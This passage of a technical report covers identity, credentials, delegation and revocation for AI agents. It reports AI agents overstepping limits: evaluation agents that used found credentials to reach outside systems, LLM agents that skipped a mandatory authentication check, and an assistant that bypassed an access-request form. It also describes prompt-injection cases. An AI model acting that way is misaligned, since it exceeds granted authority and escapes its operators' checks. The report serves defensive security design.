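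Galluzzo concedes that standards are normally much more mature when his centre begins this kind of project. The centre plans to test commercial products in its laboratory and publish a practice guide with example designs. Until that guide is available, the tenets are more useful for evaluating a design than for building one.

### Products

The large cloud providers have built agent identities into their platforms. In 2025, Microsoft announced Entra Agent ID, which puts agents in the same directory as a company's employees and applications. Amazon's AgentCore Identity, from the same year, keeps a directory of agents and a vault for the tokens and keys they need for outside services. Google can give agents on its Agent Engine service an identity based on SPIFFE. These services are convenient for agents that run on the provider's platform, but a company with agents on several platforms may end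 up with several registers to reconcile.

Independent vendors offer a wider range of functions. Agent Security Index's *Agent identity & authorization* (2026), a product directory, lists 16 tools, two of which are open source or have an open-source edition. Aembit keeps credentials for other services away from the agent. Since October it has also managed employees' personal agents. Each gets its own identity, which is tied to the employee but can be revoked separately by the company. BeyondTrust looks for agents on employees' computers and tries to distinguish their actions from the user's. Auth0 handles user logins and access to online services for companies that build agents. Astrix Security has been acquired and no longer sells new standalone licences, so a buyer should ask how to move the register elsewhere.

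The directory checks its entries against vendors' websites and other public sources, but its laboratory tests of these products are pending, so it shows what vendors say they offer, not how well the products work. "Agent identity" can mean anything from an inventory of agents to a private key for each one. Before buying, a company should ask what evidence the product checks before it issues a credential, how long the credential lasts, and whether the agent ever sees the secrets it uses.

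### Unregistered agents

The most basic failure is that an agent never enters the register. An employee may start one on a laptop, or a developer may build one for a test and forget it. Mark McClain, the head of SailPoint, argues in @IT's *企業が知らない“野良ID”、「想定よりはるかに多い」* ("Stray IDs unknown to companies are 'far more numerous than expected'") that employees are fairly easy to count because a company pays them, but nothing comparable exists for software. He claims that every trial of his firm's discovery tool has found many more agents and other non-human identities than the customer expected.

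SailPoint research reported by Help Net Security found that 79% of enterprises have agents in production and only 2% have identity controls designed for agents. It also found that 24% "govern agentic security", so the result depends heavily on how the question defines control. SailPoint sells such controls and has an interest in the lower figure.

The company can look for unregistered agents by comparing its register with other records. Warning signs include traffic to an AI provider from a machine with no registered agent, and an API key created for a test but still in use months later. The US National Security Agency advises developers to keep a trusted registry and deny access to any identity or key outside it, according to *What the NSA Agentic AI Advisory Actually Requires*, a post by the vendor Permit.io. Denying access is stronger than searching, but it only protects systems that check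 the registry, and it doesn't stop an agent that uses the head buyer's password.

An entry can also remain after its agent is retired. Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* describes a risk framework from the Kantara Initiative, an identity industry group. Its risks include identities orphaned when agents are retired, and dormant credentials that an attacker could exploit. With SPIRE, the agent's last certificate expires within the hour, but any program that matches the remaining entry's selectors can obtain a new certificate. The company should delete the entry when it retires the agent.

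### Several agents under one identity

SPIRE can accidentally give two agents the same identity. If the only selector is the service account "buyer", and a developer later runs an invoice-reading agent under that account, SPIRE will certify the new agent as purchasing-agent-1. The invoice-reading agent can then place orders, and the log will attribute them to the purchasing agent. Adding the container's hash as a selector would prevent this.

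Entrust recommends a separate identity for every instance of an agent, but copies of the same agent need a common name if they are to share one daily limit. SPIRE gives each running copy its own certificate, so the ordering system can apply the limit to the shared name and record the certificate's serial number to show which copy placed the order. Two serial numbers in use at once are normal if the company is running two copies, or briefly during a renewal. Otherwise, they may mean that another program has obtained the identity. The same private key in use on two machines is a clearer sign of trouble, since somebody must have copied it.

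### Secrets left in files

SPIFFE doesn't remove every secret from an agent's environment. A supplier's website may accept only a password or an API key, and an agent that can read files may find keys nobody meant it to have. According to the Kantara article, OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during cybersecurity evaluations. The agents found working Hugging Face credentials, shared access information with one another and reached systems outside the evaluation.

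The company can keep such keys in a vault that the agent's program opens with its SPIFFE certificate. It is safer to have a separate program add the key to outgoing requests, so the agent never holds it and can't reveal it. To find leaks, the company can scan its files and logs for strings that look like keys. It can also plant a decoy key that grants no access. Any attempt to use the decoy shows that a person or agent is trying keys they have found.

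### The right container with the wrong instructions

Attestation covers only what the selectors describe. Many agents are written in Python and run inside a program called an interpreter. If SPIRE checks the hash of the running executable, it gets the interpreter's hash, which is the same for every Python agent on the machine. Checking the container's hash is better because the container normally includes the agent's code. But agents often load their instructions from a database when they start, and many call an AI model on another company's servers. Somebody can change the instructions or the model without altering the container, and SPIRE will still renew the certificate.

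A related problem, which Kantara's framework calls "identity drift", occurs when an agent gains new capabilities while its permissions and the trust placed in it stay the same. For example, a developer might give the purchasing agent a tool for changing suppliers' bank details. Its name and certificate would still look right, although nobody had approved an agent that can redirect payments.

*Agentic identity and access control* (2026), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, proposes binding each agent's short-lived identity to verifiable claims, such as a signature on its current code and model, and checking those claims at every critical operation. The purchasing agent's launcher could hash the agent's instructions and list of tools, and refuse to start the agent if the hash differs from that of the approved version. Recording the hash with each order would make later changes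 visible, provided that the agent can't control the launcher. The company can check files it holds fairly easily, but for a model on somebody else's servers it usually has to trust the provider.

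## Verifying agents from other organisations

The purchasing agent's certificate works only on systems that already trust the company's SPIRE server. An outside supplier can read the name purchasing-agent-1 but can't tell whether the signature is genuine. The two firms could exchange public keys in advance, which is called federation. With 40 approved suppliers, the company would need 40 such arrangements.

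Kalyanasundaram's 2026 workshop paper, *Identity and Access Management for AI Agents*, identifies two drawbacks of conventional federation. Both firms have to set it up before their agents first interact. The company's identity provider, the server that vouches for its agents, must also be online at every login and can see where each agent logs in. Decentralised identifiers (DIDs) and verifiable credentials avoid both problems. The company signs a credential once, the agent carries it, and a supplier can check it without contacting the company's identity provider.

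### Checking a credential step by step

Suppose the purchasing agent wants to order toner from a newly approved supplier, whose sales agent it has never dealt with. The purchasing agent's DID is `did:example:buyer-1`. The middle part, "example", stands for the DID's method, which determines where to look up the identifier, such as on a shared ledger or a website. The lookup returns a DID document containing the agent's public keys and network addresses.

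The purchasing agent also holds this credential:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Issuer | `did:example:company` |
| Subject | `did:example:buyer-1` |
| Claims | May order office supplies for the company, up to €500 per order |
| Valid until | 31 December |
| Status | Entry 5,120 in the issuer's status list |
| Signature | Made with the issuer's private key |

The sales agent checks it in five steps:

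1. It resolves the identifier. The purchasing agent sends its DID, and the sales agent looks up the DID document and finds the public key. Anybody can send somebody else's DID, so this proves nothing yet.
2. It challenges the key. The sales agent sends a fresh random number. The purchasing agent puts this number, the supplier's name and the credential into a package called a verifiable presentation and signs it. The sales agent verifies the signature with the key from step 1.
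3. It checks the issuer's signature. The sales agent looks for the company's DID on its list of trusted issuers, resolves it and verifies the signature on the credential. It also checks that the credential has not expired and that its subject is buyer-1, since the purchasing agent could otherwise present a credential stolen from another agent.
4. It checks the status. The issuer publishes a long list of bits, one for each credential, and changes a bit to 1 when it withdraws that credential. The sales agent downloads the whole list and reads entry 5,120, so the issuer can't tell which credential it was checking.
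5. It applies the supplier's own policy. The credential shows that the company lets this agent spend €500, but the supplier still has to decide whether to sell to the company, and whether to ask for payment in advance.

The agents then swap roles, because the purchasing agent needs to know that it is about to pay the real supplier.

Including the supplier's name in step 2 prevents a relay attack. Without it, a dishonest supplier could contact another seller, receive that seller's random number and pass it to the purchasing agent as its own. The purchasing agent would sign it, and the dishonest supplier could then place orders with the other seller in the agent's name. The five steps cover only the login, so the purchasing agent should also sign the order.

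### A prototype run by language models

*AI Agents with Decentralized Identifiers and Verifiable Credentials* (Rodriguez Garzon, Vaziry and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype with two organisations. Each has two agents, one of which only issues credentials. The team built one organisation's agents with LangChain and the other's with AutoGen, two common software frameworks, to imitate the variety that agents would meet in practice. The agents' DID documents are on a public test ledger operated by the Canadian province of British Columbia. Anyone can read an agent's document, but only the holder of the agent's private key can change it.

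A new agent starts with a basic credential confirming that it belongs to its organisation. It shows this to the issuing agent, which checks it and supplies a second credential listing the new agent's roles or permissions. Agents from different organisations then show each other their second credentials over Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol for communication between agents from different makers.

Ordinary software tools create and verify the signatures, but the language model runs the procedure. Its instructions describe the steps in plain English, and it selects which tool to call next and what to send to the other agent. Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues chose this design partly because credentials in their system may contain free text, images or sound, which a language model can interpret. The design would also let the agents adapt the procedure to the situation.

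They tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and the "mini" version of each, running the login and issuing procedure 100 times per model in each organisation and the login between organisations 10 times per model. GPT-4.1 succeeded in nearly all runs between organisations and within the AutoGen organisation, but its success rate within the LangChain organisation was low. The instructions were largely the same, so reliability depended heavily on details such as how each framework gives the model its tools.

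Some models asked again for data they had already received. Some waited indefinitely after a successful login instead of requesting the new credential. Others omitted or misspelled fields when copying a credential, which invalidated its signature. The procedure was also slow. Almost all the delay came from the models, while ledger lookups and cryptography took less than 1% of the time. Each credential was a long text that a model processed several times, using many tokens.

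Most of these failures caused delays but did not weaken security, because verification rejects a misspelled credential. One run was more serious. An agent failed to authenticate itself, but the two agents agreed that checking one side was enough and went ahead with issuing a credential, even though their instructions required both checks. A signature scheme can't prevent this, because it only helps if somebody runs the verification.

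This happened once in about 800 runs that included issuing a credential, and one case is too few to estimate a rate. If it did happen that often, an agent that logged in for each of 120 orders a day would skip a check about once a week. The tests also did not include an attacker trying to persuade an agent to skip a check. Newer models would probably make fewer copying mistakes, but there is little reason to let any model decide whether a mandatory check takes place. Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues plan to move the handling of credentials into deterministic code. The model would still start conversations, interpret claims and decide which credentials to share.

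### AgentDID

An agent's credentials can remain valid after it has stopped working properly. *AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds two tests of an agent's current state to the usual checks of its DID and credentials.

In the readiness probe, the verifier sends a small job that uses the tools the real task will need. In one example, the agent must summarise a text, look up the current date and compute the text's SHA-256 hash, all before a deadline. The verifier can check the hash exactly, and uses a language model to judge whether the rest of the answer matches the tools' output. A slow answer suggests the agent is overloaded.

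The context check tests whether both agents have the same record of their conversation. Each agent puts its record into a standard format and hashes it. The agent being checked signs its hash *h*₁ and sends it to the verifier, which compares it with its own hash *h*₂. If *h*₁ ≠ *h*₂, one of them has lost or changed part of the record, perhaps because the agent being checked restarted halfway through negotiating a price.

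The team tested the system on Sepolia, a test network for the Ethereum blockchain. Registering a DID took about 15 seconds and would have cost an estimated $0.88 on the main network. Registering a new DID for each of the purchasing agent's 44,000 orders a year would cost nearly $39,000, so on this kind of ledger it makes more sense to register the deployed agent once.

A complete check took about 13.5 seconds, of which roughly 6.5 went on identity, about the same on the readiness probe and less than one on the context. Throughput rose from 0.07 checks a second with one pair of agents to 3.25 with 50 pairs working at once. This is close to what simple division predicts:

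1 / 13.5 ≈ 0.07 and 50 / 13.5 ≈ 3.7

The system hardly slowed down with up to 50 pairs. But Xu and colleagues set out to manage the identities of millions of agents, and a test with 50 pairs gives little evidence of how the system would perform at that scale. A purchasing agent that made 120 checks a day would wait an extra 27 minutes, which is tolerable.

The state tests reveal less about an agent's state than their name suggests. An agent could forward the readiness probe to a more capable agent and return that agent's answer. The context check shows that a program has stored the conversation, not that the model is using it. It would also miss planted stock figures that the purchasing agent read elsewhere. Xu and colleagues offer a proof that attackers can't fake an agent's state, but they define readiness as the behaviour that the probe observes, so that part of the result is almost true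 by definition. Their presentation includes the random number but does not name the intended verifier, which could allow the relay attack. Their procedure also checks expiry dates but not whether the issuer has withdrawn the credential.

### Name services, key-based identifiers and signed web requests

An agent has to find another organisation's agent before it can check that agent's credentials. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* includes an agent name service, which resembles the internet's domain name system but lets an agent search by capability. The purchasing agent might search for agents that sell office supplies, use A2A and hold a certain compliance credential. The service would return a signed record with each seller's DID, address and relevant credentials. The purchasing agent would then avoid contacting unsuitable sellers, but would still have to run the checks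 itself. The service's operator also gains influence over which sellers the agents find. Huang and his co-authors proposed the service in 2025, giving conceptual examples but no measurements.

A2A has a simpler method of discovery. An organisation publishes an "agent card" at a fixed address on its website, listing the agent's skills and how to log in. The publisher can sign the card, but as Otsuka and colleagues point out, no third party vouches for its contents. Xu and colleagues cite an analysis by the security firm Trustwave in which a malicious agent wins tasks from honest agents by exaggerating its abilities on its card, without having to lie about who it is.

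Self-certifying identifiers do without any registry. The identifier is a hash of the agent's public key:

id = SHA-256(pk)

A supplier that receives *pk* and a signature can hash the key, compare the result with the identifier and verify the signature. This confirms that it is dealing with the holder of the same key as before. But a new key produces a new identifier, so the supplier will not recognise an agent that replaces its key after a theft. The agent could sign a statement linking the two keys, but so could the thief.

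The IETF's Web Bot Auth working group is developing a way for agents to sign their requests to ordinary websites. In its draft, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), the agent signs its requests and includes the address of a page that lists its public keys. The website fetches the page, verifies the signature and treats the page's address as the agent's identifier, so the agent can change its key without losing its identity. If the website can't fetch the page but already has the key, it uses a hash of the key as the identifier instead.

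A valid signature shows that somebody with a key listed on that page signed the request. It doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is honest or whether it may place an order. Meunier and Major deliberately leave out permissions and delegation. Their protocol helps a website recognise honest agents that want to be recognised, for example so that the website can give each one a fair share of its capacity.

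A supplier that wants to take orders this way should require agents to sign the type of request, the full address and a hash of the contents. The draft requires agents to sign only the website's name. Anyone who obtains such a signature can attach it to any other request to that site until it expires, and the recommended maximum is 24 hours. For example, a signature from a price enquiry could be used to authenticate an order.

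| Method | What the supplier learns | When the agent changes its key | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| DID with a verifiable credential | What a trusted issuer has signed about the agent | The DID stays the same | World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standards, with prototypes for agents |
| Agent name service | Which agents claim a capability, and where they are | The name still leads to the DID | Proposal from 2025 |
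| Self-certifying identifier | That the same key is in use as before | The identifier changes | Fallback in Web Bot Auth |
| Web Bot Auth | Which web address publishes the agent's key | The address stays the same | Working-group draft of 1 September 2026 |

The Web Bot Auth draft, by Meunier and Major of Cloudflare and Google, is further along than most proposals for agents because an IETF working group backs it and it is intended to become a standard. It can still change, and the current version expires in March 2027. A companion draft, IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), would let agents publish their purpose and expected number of requests.

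### Whether agents need a new identity system

Huang and his co-authors call three established standards "fundamentally inadequate" for systems of many agents: OAuth 2.0, OpenID Connect (which adds logins to OAuth) and SAML (an older standard for using one organisation's login at another). NIST's August post instead starts from protocols that companies already run, such as SPIFFE and OAuth. Kalyanasundaram, who works for the identity software company WSO2, also wants to extend existing standards and treat new mechanisms as a last resort.

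In one of Huang's examples, a disaster response, a search agent first needs maps, then has to request medical help and supplies after finding a survivor. According to the paper, OAuth would force the operator to grant sweeping permissions such as "read all data", because fetching a new token for every small permission is unworkable. But OAuth lets operators define permissions as narrowly as they like, and the example itself uses narrow ones, such as reading maps. Software can also request new tokens without human help. The sweeping permissions would therefore be the result of poor configuration, not a requirement of OAuth.

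In another example, an online shop runs thousands of assistants that each exist for a few minutes, and managing their tokens becomes a burden. Registering the assistants on a ledger would hardly reduce that burden, and at AgentDID's estimated price it would cost $880 per 1,000 assistants. Companies can create DIDs without a ledger, but they can also use SPIRE to issue short-lived certificates automatically.

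In one example, a hijacked agent has open sessions at three services, which may keep accepting it after its token has been cancelled at the source. A service that keeps an old copy of a DID document or status list has the same weakness. The proposed remedy is a central authority that tells all services to end the agent's sessions, and engineers could add one to OAuth as well.

Huang's case is stronger when an agent passes work to sub-agents. For example, a planning agent asked for financial advice might start further agents for market analysis and tax. OAuth lets an agent exchange a token for a narrower one at each step, but Kalyanasundaram concedes that nobody has solved how to limit the combined authority of a long chain. DIDs don't solve this either, because they identify the agents in the chain but somebody still has to decide what each may do.

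The best example is AlphaCorp and BetaInc, two firms that share no identity provider but whose agents need to work together. Here Kalyanasundaram agrees with Huang and recommends DIDs and verifiable credentials. The advantage grows with the number of firms. If 1,000 buyers each federate with 1,000 sellers, they need a million arrangements, whereas a shared register of issuers would need only 2,000 entries. The gain is modest for a company with 40 approved suppliers, because it already negotiates with each of them and could exchange keys at the same time.

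The examples used to support existing standards also have limits. Kalyanasundaram describes a May 2025 demonstration in which researchers hid instructions in a public post on the code-sharing site GitHub. An AI assistant read them and leaked its user's private code. An OAuth token restricted to the public project would have prevented the leak. But the assistant was using its own user's account, so the case doesn't show how to trust another firm's agent. NIST's confused-deputy example, given with its ten tenets, is also inconclusive, because a rule in the ordering system can refuse an unapproved supplier whatever kind of identifier the agent has.

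Otsuka and colleagues report that the payments company Block runs SPIFFE, WIMSE and OAuth together in production. They judge SPIFFE and WIMSE ready for use, OAuth only partly suitable because it lacks delegation over several steps, and SAML unsuitable because it is designed for a person using a browser. The claim that OAuth and SAML are fundamentally inadequate therefore seems right for SAML but too strong for OAuth.

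A company can keep its existing system for its own agents and use verifiable credentials for agents from other organisations. For example, a supplier could check a purchasing agent's credential once, then give the agent a short-lived OAuth token for the order. This seems the most sensible design for firms that trade with strangers, since it doesn't require them to replace a system that already works.

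### Who may issue a credential

Anyone with a key pair can issue a credential, but the sales agent accepts only credentials from issuers on its trusted list, which somebody has to compile. Huang and his co-authors expect most issuers to be government agencies or big IT companies. In Kalyanasundaram's scheme, the agent's own organisation signs the credential, and suppliers consult a shared register of acceptable issuers. Xu and colleagues assume that issuers do their job correctly.

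The right issuer for a credential depends on the claim. The company is the best source for "this agent may spend €500 of our money", since it will be paying. The supplier has less reason to trust the company's own claims that it pays its bills and exists as a legal entity. A credit agency could confirm the first, and a business register could confirm the second. The supplier may therefore want two credentials, one from the register about the company and one from the company about the agent.

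Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues say that how to identify trustworthy credential issuers, and under what law others can rely on them, is unresolved. They suggest adapting eIDAS, the EU regulation on electronic identification, under which authorities monitor trusted issuers and share lists of them. eIDAS was written for people and legal entities such as companies, not AI agents, but the credential of a company's agent could build on the company's own.

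An issuer should also not let a language model approve requests alone. The skipped check in the prototype happened during issuing. A mistake there does more harm than one in a single login because every supplier that trusts the issuer will accept the resulting credential. Free-text claims are another risk because a dishonest agent could present a self-issued credential containing instructions for the model that reads it. The sales agent's software should verify the issuer and signature before showing any of the text to the model.

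### Why a new identifier has no reputation

A DID costs little or nothing to create and is easy to abandon. A seller could take €480 for toner, deliver nothing and return the next day under a new DID. Even at $0.88 per registration, the fraud would be very profitable. Meunier and Major acknowledge the same problem with web addresses but don't try to prevent it.

Let *g* be what a seller gains by cheating, *c* the cost of a new identifier and *R* the future profit that the old identifier's good name would have brought. A purely self-interested seller is better off staying honest only if

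g < c + R

A new identifier has an *R* close to zero and a negligible *c*, so the threat of losing it doesn't deter cheating. The purchasing agent can compensate by making *g* small, for example by paying new sellers only on delivery. It can also accept only sellers with a credential from an issuer that gives each firm just one, so a firm caught cheating can't start again with a new credential.

Reputation scores alone aren't enough to verify an agent, because a cheat can create 100 identifiers and have them rate one another highly. Huang's framework includes reputation credentials, such as a score from "CommunityX". Their value depends on how hard it is to join that community and influence its scores.

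### Limiting what suppliers can learn

The drawback of a long-lived DID is that suppliers can pool their records of the agent. Its credential may also reveal things they don't need to know, such as its daily limit or the head buyer's name. Meunier and Major advise against tying a key to a particular person and prefer keys that represent a role or a company.

Selective disclosure lets the agent show some claims and hide the others. In a common method, the issuer adds a random number, called a salt, to each claim and hashes the two together:

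hᵢ = SHA-256(saltᵢ, claimᵢ)

The issuer signs the list of hashes. To show its limit of €500 per order, the agent reveals that claim and its salt. The supplier recomputes the hash and finds it in the signed list. The salts keep the supplier from working out the other claims by hashing guesses, just as the random number protects the commitment to the day's log.

This hides claims but doesn't stop tracking. The signature and hashes are the same every time the agent shows the credential, so two suppliers can tell they have seen the same credential. The company could issue a batch of credentials with different salts and DIDs, and have the agent use each only once.

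Anonymous credentials solve the problem with a zero-knowledge proof. The agent keeps the credential and the issuer's signature to itself. It proves that it knows a credential *d* and a signature *s* such that

Verify(pk_issuer, d, s) succeeds, and the order limit in d is at least €480

The supplier learns that both statements are true. The agent makes a new proof each time, and the proofs share nothing that suppliers could use to link them. Otsuka and colleagues list this property, called unlinkability, and selective disclosure as uses of zero-knowledge proofs for agents. The proof covers the contents of the credential, not how the agent has behaved.

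The agent's anonymity depends on how many companies could hold a credential from the same issuer. If the company issues the credential itself, the issuer's public key identifies the company. A trade association with 5,000 members would be a better issuer, because the agent could belong to any of them. The agent must also avoid showing its usual DID or connecting from a recognisable network address. For an order, the delivery address and payment usually identify the company, so anonymous credentials are most useful for price enquiries, where a supplier needs to know only that the agent belongs to a genuine business.

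Complete anonymity would make abuse harder to control, because a supplier couldn't tell whether 100 enquiries came from 100 agents or from one. It would also make withdrawing credentials harder, because a credential's entry number in a status list, such as 5,120, identifies it. The agent would have to prove that its credential hasn't been withdrawn without revealing which credential it holds.

One compromise is to give the agent a different pseudonym at each supplier. The credential contains a secret number *k*, and the agent computes

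pseudonym = H(k, supplier's name)

where *H* is a hash function, and proves that it used the *k* in its credential. One supplier always sees the same pseudonym, so it can limit the agent's enquiries and remember bad behaviour. Another supplier sees a different pseudonym and can't connect the two. The agent can then build up a reputation with each supplier, but it can't take that reputation to the next one without giving up some of its privacy.

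## Delegating authority to an agent and revoking it

Once the ordering system knows that a request comes from purchasing-agent-1, it must still determine whom the agent is acting for and what that person has allowed. The agent may be restocking on its own, or buying toner because the head buyer asked for it. Kalyanasundaram treats these as separate modes. An agent working on its own uses permissions that the company gave it in advance. An agent working for somebody has part of that person's authority and must never be able to do more than that person could. For example, the head buyer, who can sign contracts of up to €50,000, might delegate only orders of up to €500.

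### Exchanging one token for another

The usual way to delegate within OAuth is token exchange, which Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define as an IETF standard. For the purchasing agent, it could work like this:

1. The head buyer logs in and allows the agent to act for her. The agent's program receives a token that represents her, the subject token.
2. The agent sends the authorisation server this token and another that represents the agent itself, the actor token. It also states where it wants to use the new token and for what.
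3. The server checks both tokens and looks up whether this agent may act for her.
4. The server issues a new token, which the agent presents to the ordering system with its order.

Depending on its policy, the server can name both parties in the new token (delegation) or only the head buyer (impersonation).

| Field | Delegation | Impersonation |
|---|---|---|
| `sub` (whose authority) | head-buyer | head-buyer |
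| `act` (who is using it) | purchasing-agent-1 | absent |
| `aud` (where it is valid) | ordering-system | ordering-system |
| `scope` (what it allows) | orders up to €500 | orders up to €500 |
| `exp` (when it expires) | 09:05 | 09:05 |

Impersonation is still safer than a shared password because the token has the same limits and expires just as soon. But the ordering system can't tell the agent from the head buyer, so when the unexplained toner invoice arrives, the log again shows only her name.

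An agent that asks for several permissions at several services in one request gets every permission at every service. If it requests "read" and "write" for the stock database and the ordering system, it can also write to the stock database, which it has no reason to do. Two separate requests avoid this. Jones and colleagues also warn that if a server doesn't authenticate the software making the request, anybody with a stolen token can trade it for others.

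The token can name only one subject, but an agent may serve several principals within a single task, as Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* points out. If the purchasing agent combines toner requests from three departments into one order, the company has to record the other two departments elsewhere. Products also differ in how they represent the acting party. The existing specifications don't define a consistent format, so *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a common one.

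### Delegation tokens signed by the user

In token exchange, the authorisation server signs the statement that the agent may act for the head buyer. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, have the user sign it instead. Their scheme extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect and uses three tokens:

- The user's ID token is the one that ordinary logins already produce.
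- The agent-ID token identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limitations.
- The delegation token contains references to the other two, such as their hashes, together with the limits on the agent and an expiry time or an address for checking revocation. The user signs it.

A service that trusts the identity provider can check all three and see that this person authorised this agent. The head buyer can't easily deny having delegated the authority, since the signature is hers, but she needs a signing key, which an ordinary login doesn't give her.

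South and colleagues also regard limits written in plain English as too ambiguous to enforce on their own, since "sensitive data" can mean different things in different contexts. Instead, she writes what she wants, a language model translates it into formal rules, and she corrects and approves the result. Ordinary software then enforces the rules, so the limits hold even if somebody tricks the agent. The translation is the weak point, because if the model drops the €500 limit and she approves the rules without noticing, the software won't enforce that limit. South and colleagues leave testing the translation to future work.

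Rules of this kind work better for resources, such as suppliers, folders and budgets, which a company can list, than for tasks. "Buy only from these 40 suppliers" is easy to enforce, but it still lets an agent order unneeded toner from one of them. Preventing that takes a rule like "buy only what we need", which is not easy to enforce.

### Narrowing authority along a chain

Suppose the purchasing agent, which may spend €20,000 a day, starts an office-supplies agent and allows it €2,000. That agent starts an ordering agent and allows it one order of up to €300. If an attacker misleads the ordering agent, the company should lose at most €300.

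With token exchange, each agent can trade its token for a narrower one before passing work on, but the standard leaves it to the authorisation server to insist that the new token is narrower. The final token can list the earlier agents in its `act` field for information, but a service must base its access decision only on the subject and the current actor. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, note that there are no common rules for extending and checking such a list over several exchanges. Their draft proposes six formats, which differ in how much of the chain they disclose and whether recipients can verify it.

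The ordering agent's €300 order may pass through a budget service and a payment service. If each service forwarded the agent's access token, a compromised service could reuse it. *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) describes how the first service can instead exchange the access token for a short-lived signed token that identifies the user and the software and states what this transaction may do. Later services can read the new token but can't alter it, so a compromised budget service can't turn €300 into €3,000. An early IETF version of the draft explains that this information should stay constant throughout the chain. A transaction token only preserves an existing limit, so agents still have to narrow their authority before they request one.

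IETF's *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (2026) proposes extending transaction tokens with the acting agent's name and a field for its constraints. If an agent works on its own, the token's subject is the agent itself. All these tokens stay within one company's systems. *Txn-Token Chaining Profile* (Fletcher, 2026) addresses how to give a partner the same information without exposing internal credentials.

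A signed capability chain narrows authority without asking a server each time. Each party signs a grant for the next:

gᵢ = Sign(skᵢ₋₁, (pkᵢ, limitsᵢ, expiryᵢ, H(gᵢ₋₁)))

Here sk₀ is the company's private key, pkᵢ is the public key of the agent receiving the grant, and *H* is a hash function. The first grant has no predecessor, so it omits the hash. The ordering agent presents all three grants and signs the order with its own key. The ordering system verifies each signature and hash, and checks that each grant stays within the limits of the previous one and expires no later. If the office-supplies agent signs a grant for €3,000, its signature is valid, but the ordering system rejects the chain because the agent's own limit is €2,000.

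Saavedra Martinez (2026), in *Interoperable Architecture for Digital Identity Delegation for AI Agents with Blockchain Integration*, builds on South and colleagues with a design of this type. It keeps "delegation grants" separate from the credentials that identify an agent, and the verifier computes

Verify(C, π, Δ, P, S) → true or false

from the credentials *C*, a proof π that the agent controls them, the chain of grants Δ, the verifier's policy *P* and current revocation information *S*. The design is conceptual, but including *S* is a useful reminder that a valid chain may contain a grant that somebody has since withdrawn.

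None of these methods limits total spending by itself. The purchasing agent could issue eleven grants of €2,000, each below its own €20,000 limit, which together would allow €22,000. The office-supplies agent could hand out seven orders of €300 and exceed its €2,000 limit by €100. The signatures also remain valid if the ordering agent presents its grant for "one order" a second time. The ordering system therefore has to keep running totals for every agent in the chain and record which single-use grants it has already accepted.

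### The confused deputy

Narrow limits reduce the damage from a confused-deputy attack, in which somebody tricks an agent into misusing its authority, but they don't prevent the attack. Language models are easy to trick because they receive both their instructions and the documents they are working on as text.

An agent can also overstep its authority without an attacker. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* describes a test of an assistant that could file requests for access to company data. A tester mentioned that the owner of a dashboard was away and the deadline was the next day. The assistant skipped the request form and tried to change the permissions directly. This is one anecdote, but it shows why an agent shouldn't hold authority that its job doesn't require.

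Suppose the ordering agent obeys the hidden text in the price list from the earlier example and orders from an unapproved firm. Its certificate is valid, its signature matches, and its token correctly names both the agent and the head buyer. Identity checks can't stop the order, because the right agent sent it. The head buyer's name may make the order look more trustworthy, although she never saw it.

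According to Biometric Update, NIST holds that "guardrails alone are insufficient", so it combines four controls. Two of them, deterministic decisions and rules that the agent can't influence, stop this order. The other two, limited delegation and minimal access, reduce the damage if the list of approved suppliers contains a mistake, because the agent can't buy anything that the head buyer couldn't and can place only one order of up to €300.

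The combination wouldn't stop an agent from following hidden instructions to do something within the rules, such as buy €290 of unneeded toner from an approved supplier. Behaviour analytics may detect that. Purchasing rules also don't prevent leaks. Kalyanasundaram cites the software developer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, untrusted instructions and a way to send data out. An agent that reads suppliers' documents and can send email should therefore not also have access to confidential contracts.

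A company can require human approval for unusual orders, such as the first one from a new supplier. The *Biometric Update* piece recommends requiring something the agent can't produce, such as a tap on the buyer's security key, and recording exactly what the buyer saw. The approval should cover only that order and expire if the agent doesn't use it. If the system accepts an order but its reply gets lost, the agent will try again. The piece recommends that an identical retry return the original order number instead of creating a second order.

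### How long a revoked agent can keep acting

Suppose the company discovers at 10:00 that somebody has misled the purchasing agent, and revokes its authority. When the agent has to stop depends on how the revocation reaches other systems. The table uses example settings, not measurements.

| Method | Longest delay | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for a ten-minute token to expire | 10 minutes | The agent may already have exchanged it for another |
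| Status list, published every 5 minutes and stored by suppliers for 15 | 20 minutes | A supplier may keep using an old copy |
| Push signal to every service | Seconds | A service may miss the message or never have subscribed |
| Ask the authorisation server at every request | Almost none | No agent can work while the server is down |

With a push signal, the company's identity system instructs each service to end the agent's sessions. The OpenID Foundation's Continuous Access Evaluation Profile defines messages for this. Push signals are fast, but a company should also give the agent's credentials short lifetimes, so that a service that misses the message soon stops accepting the agent.

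Even ten minutes is a long time when software can place 200 orders in a few minutes. The quickest way to stop the agent within the company is to set its limit in the ordering system to zero, which blocks its next order whatever tokens it holds. This doesn't stop the agent from ordering from suppliers that accept its credential directly, and it doesn't cancel orders they have already accepted.

Sub-agents make the delay longer than the table suggests. Jones and colleagues specify that an exchange doesn't create a tight link between the old token and the new one, and that revoking one doesn't generally revoke the other. Say the purchasing agent's token lasts an hour, the office-supplies agent's 30 minutes and the ordering agent's ten. The server issued the first token just before 10:00. At 10:59, the office-supplies agent, which nobody has revoked, exchanges it for one that lasts until 11:29.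 At 11:28, the ordering agent exchanges that for another, which lasts until 11:38. In general, the longest delay is close to

L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₙ

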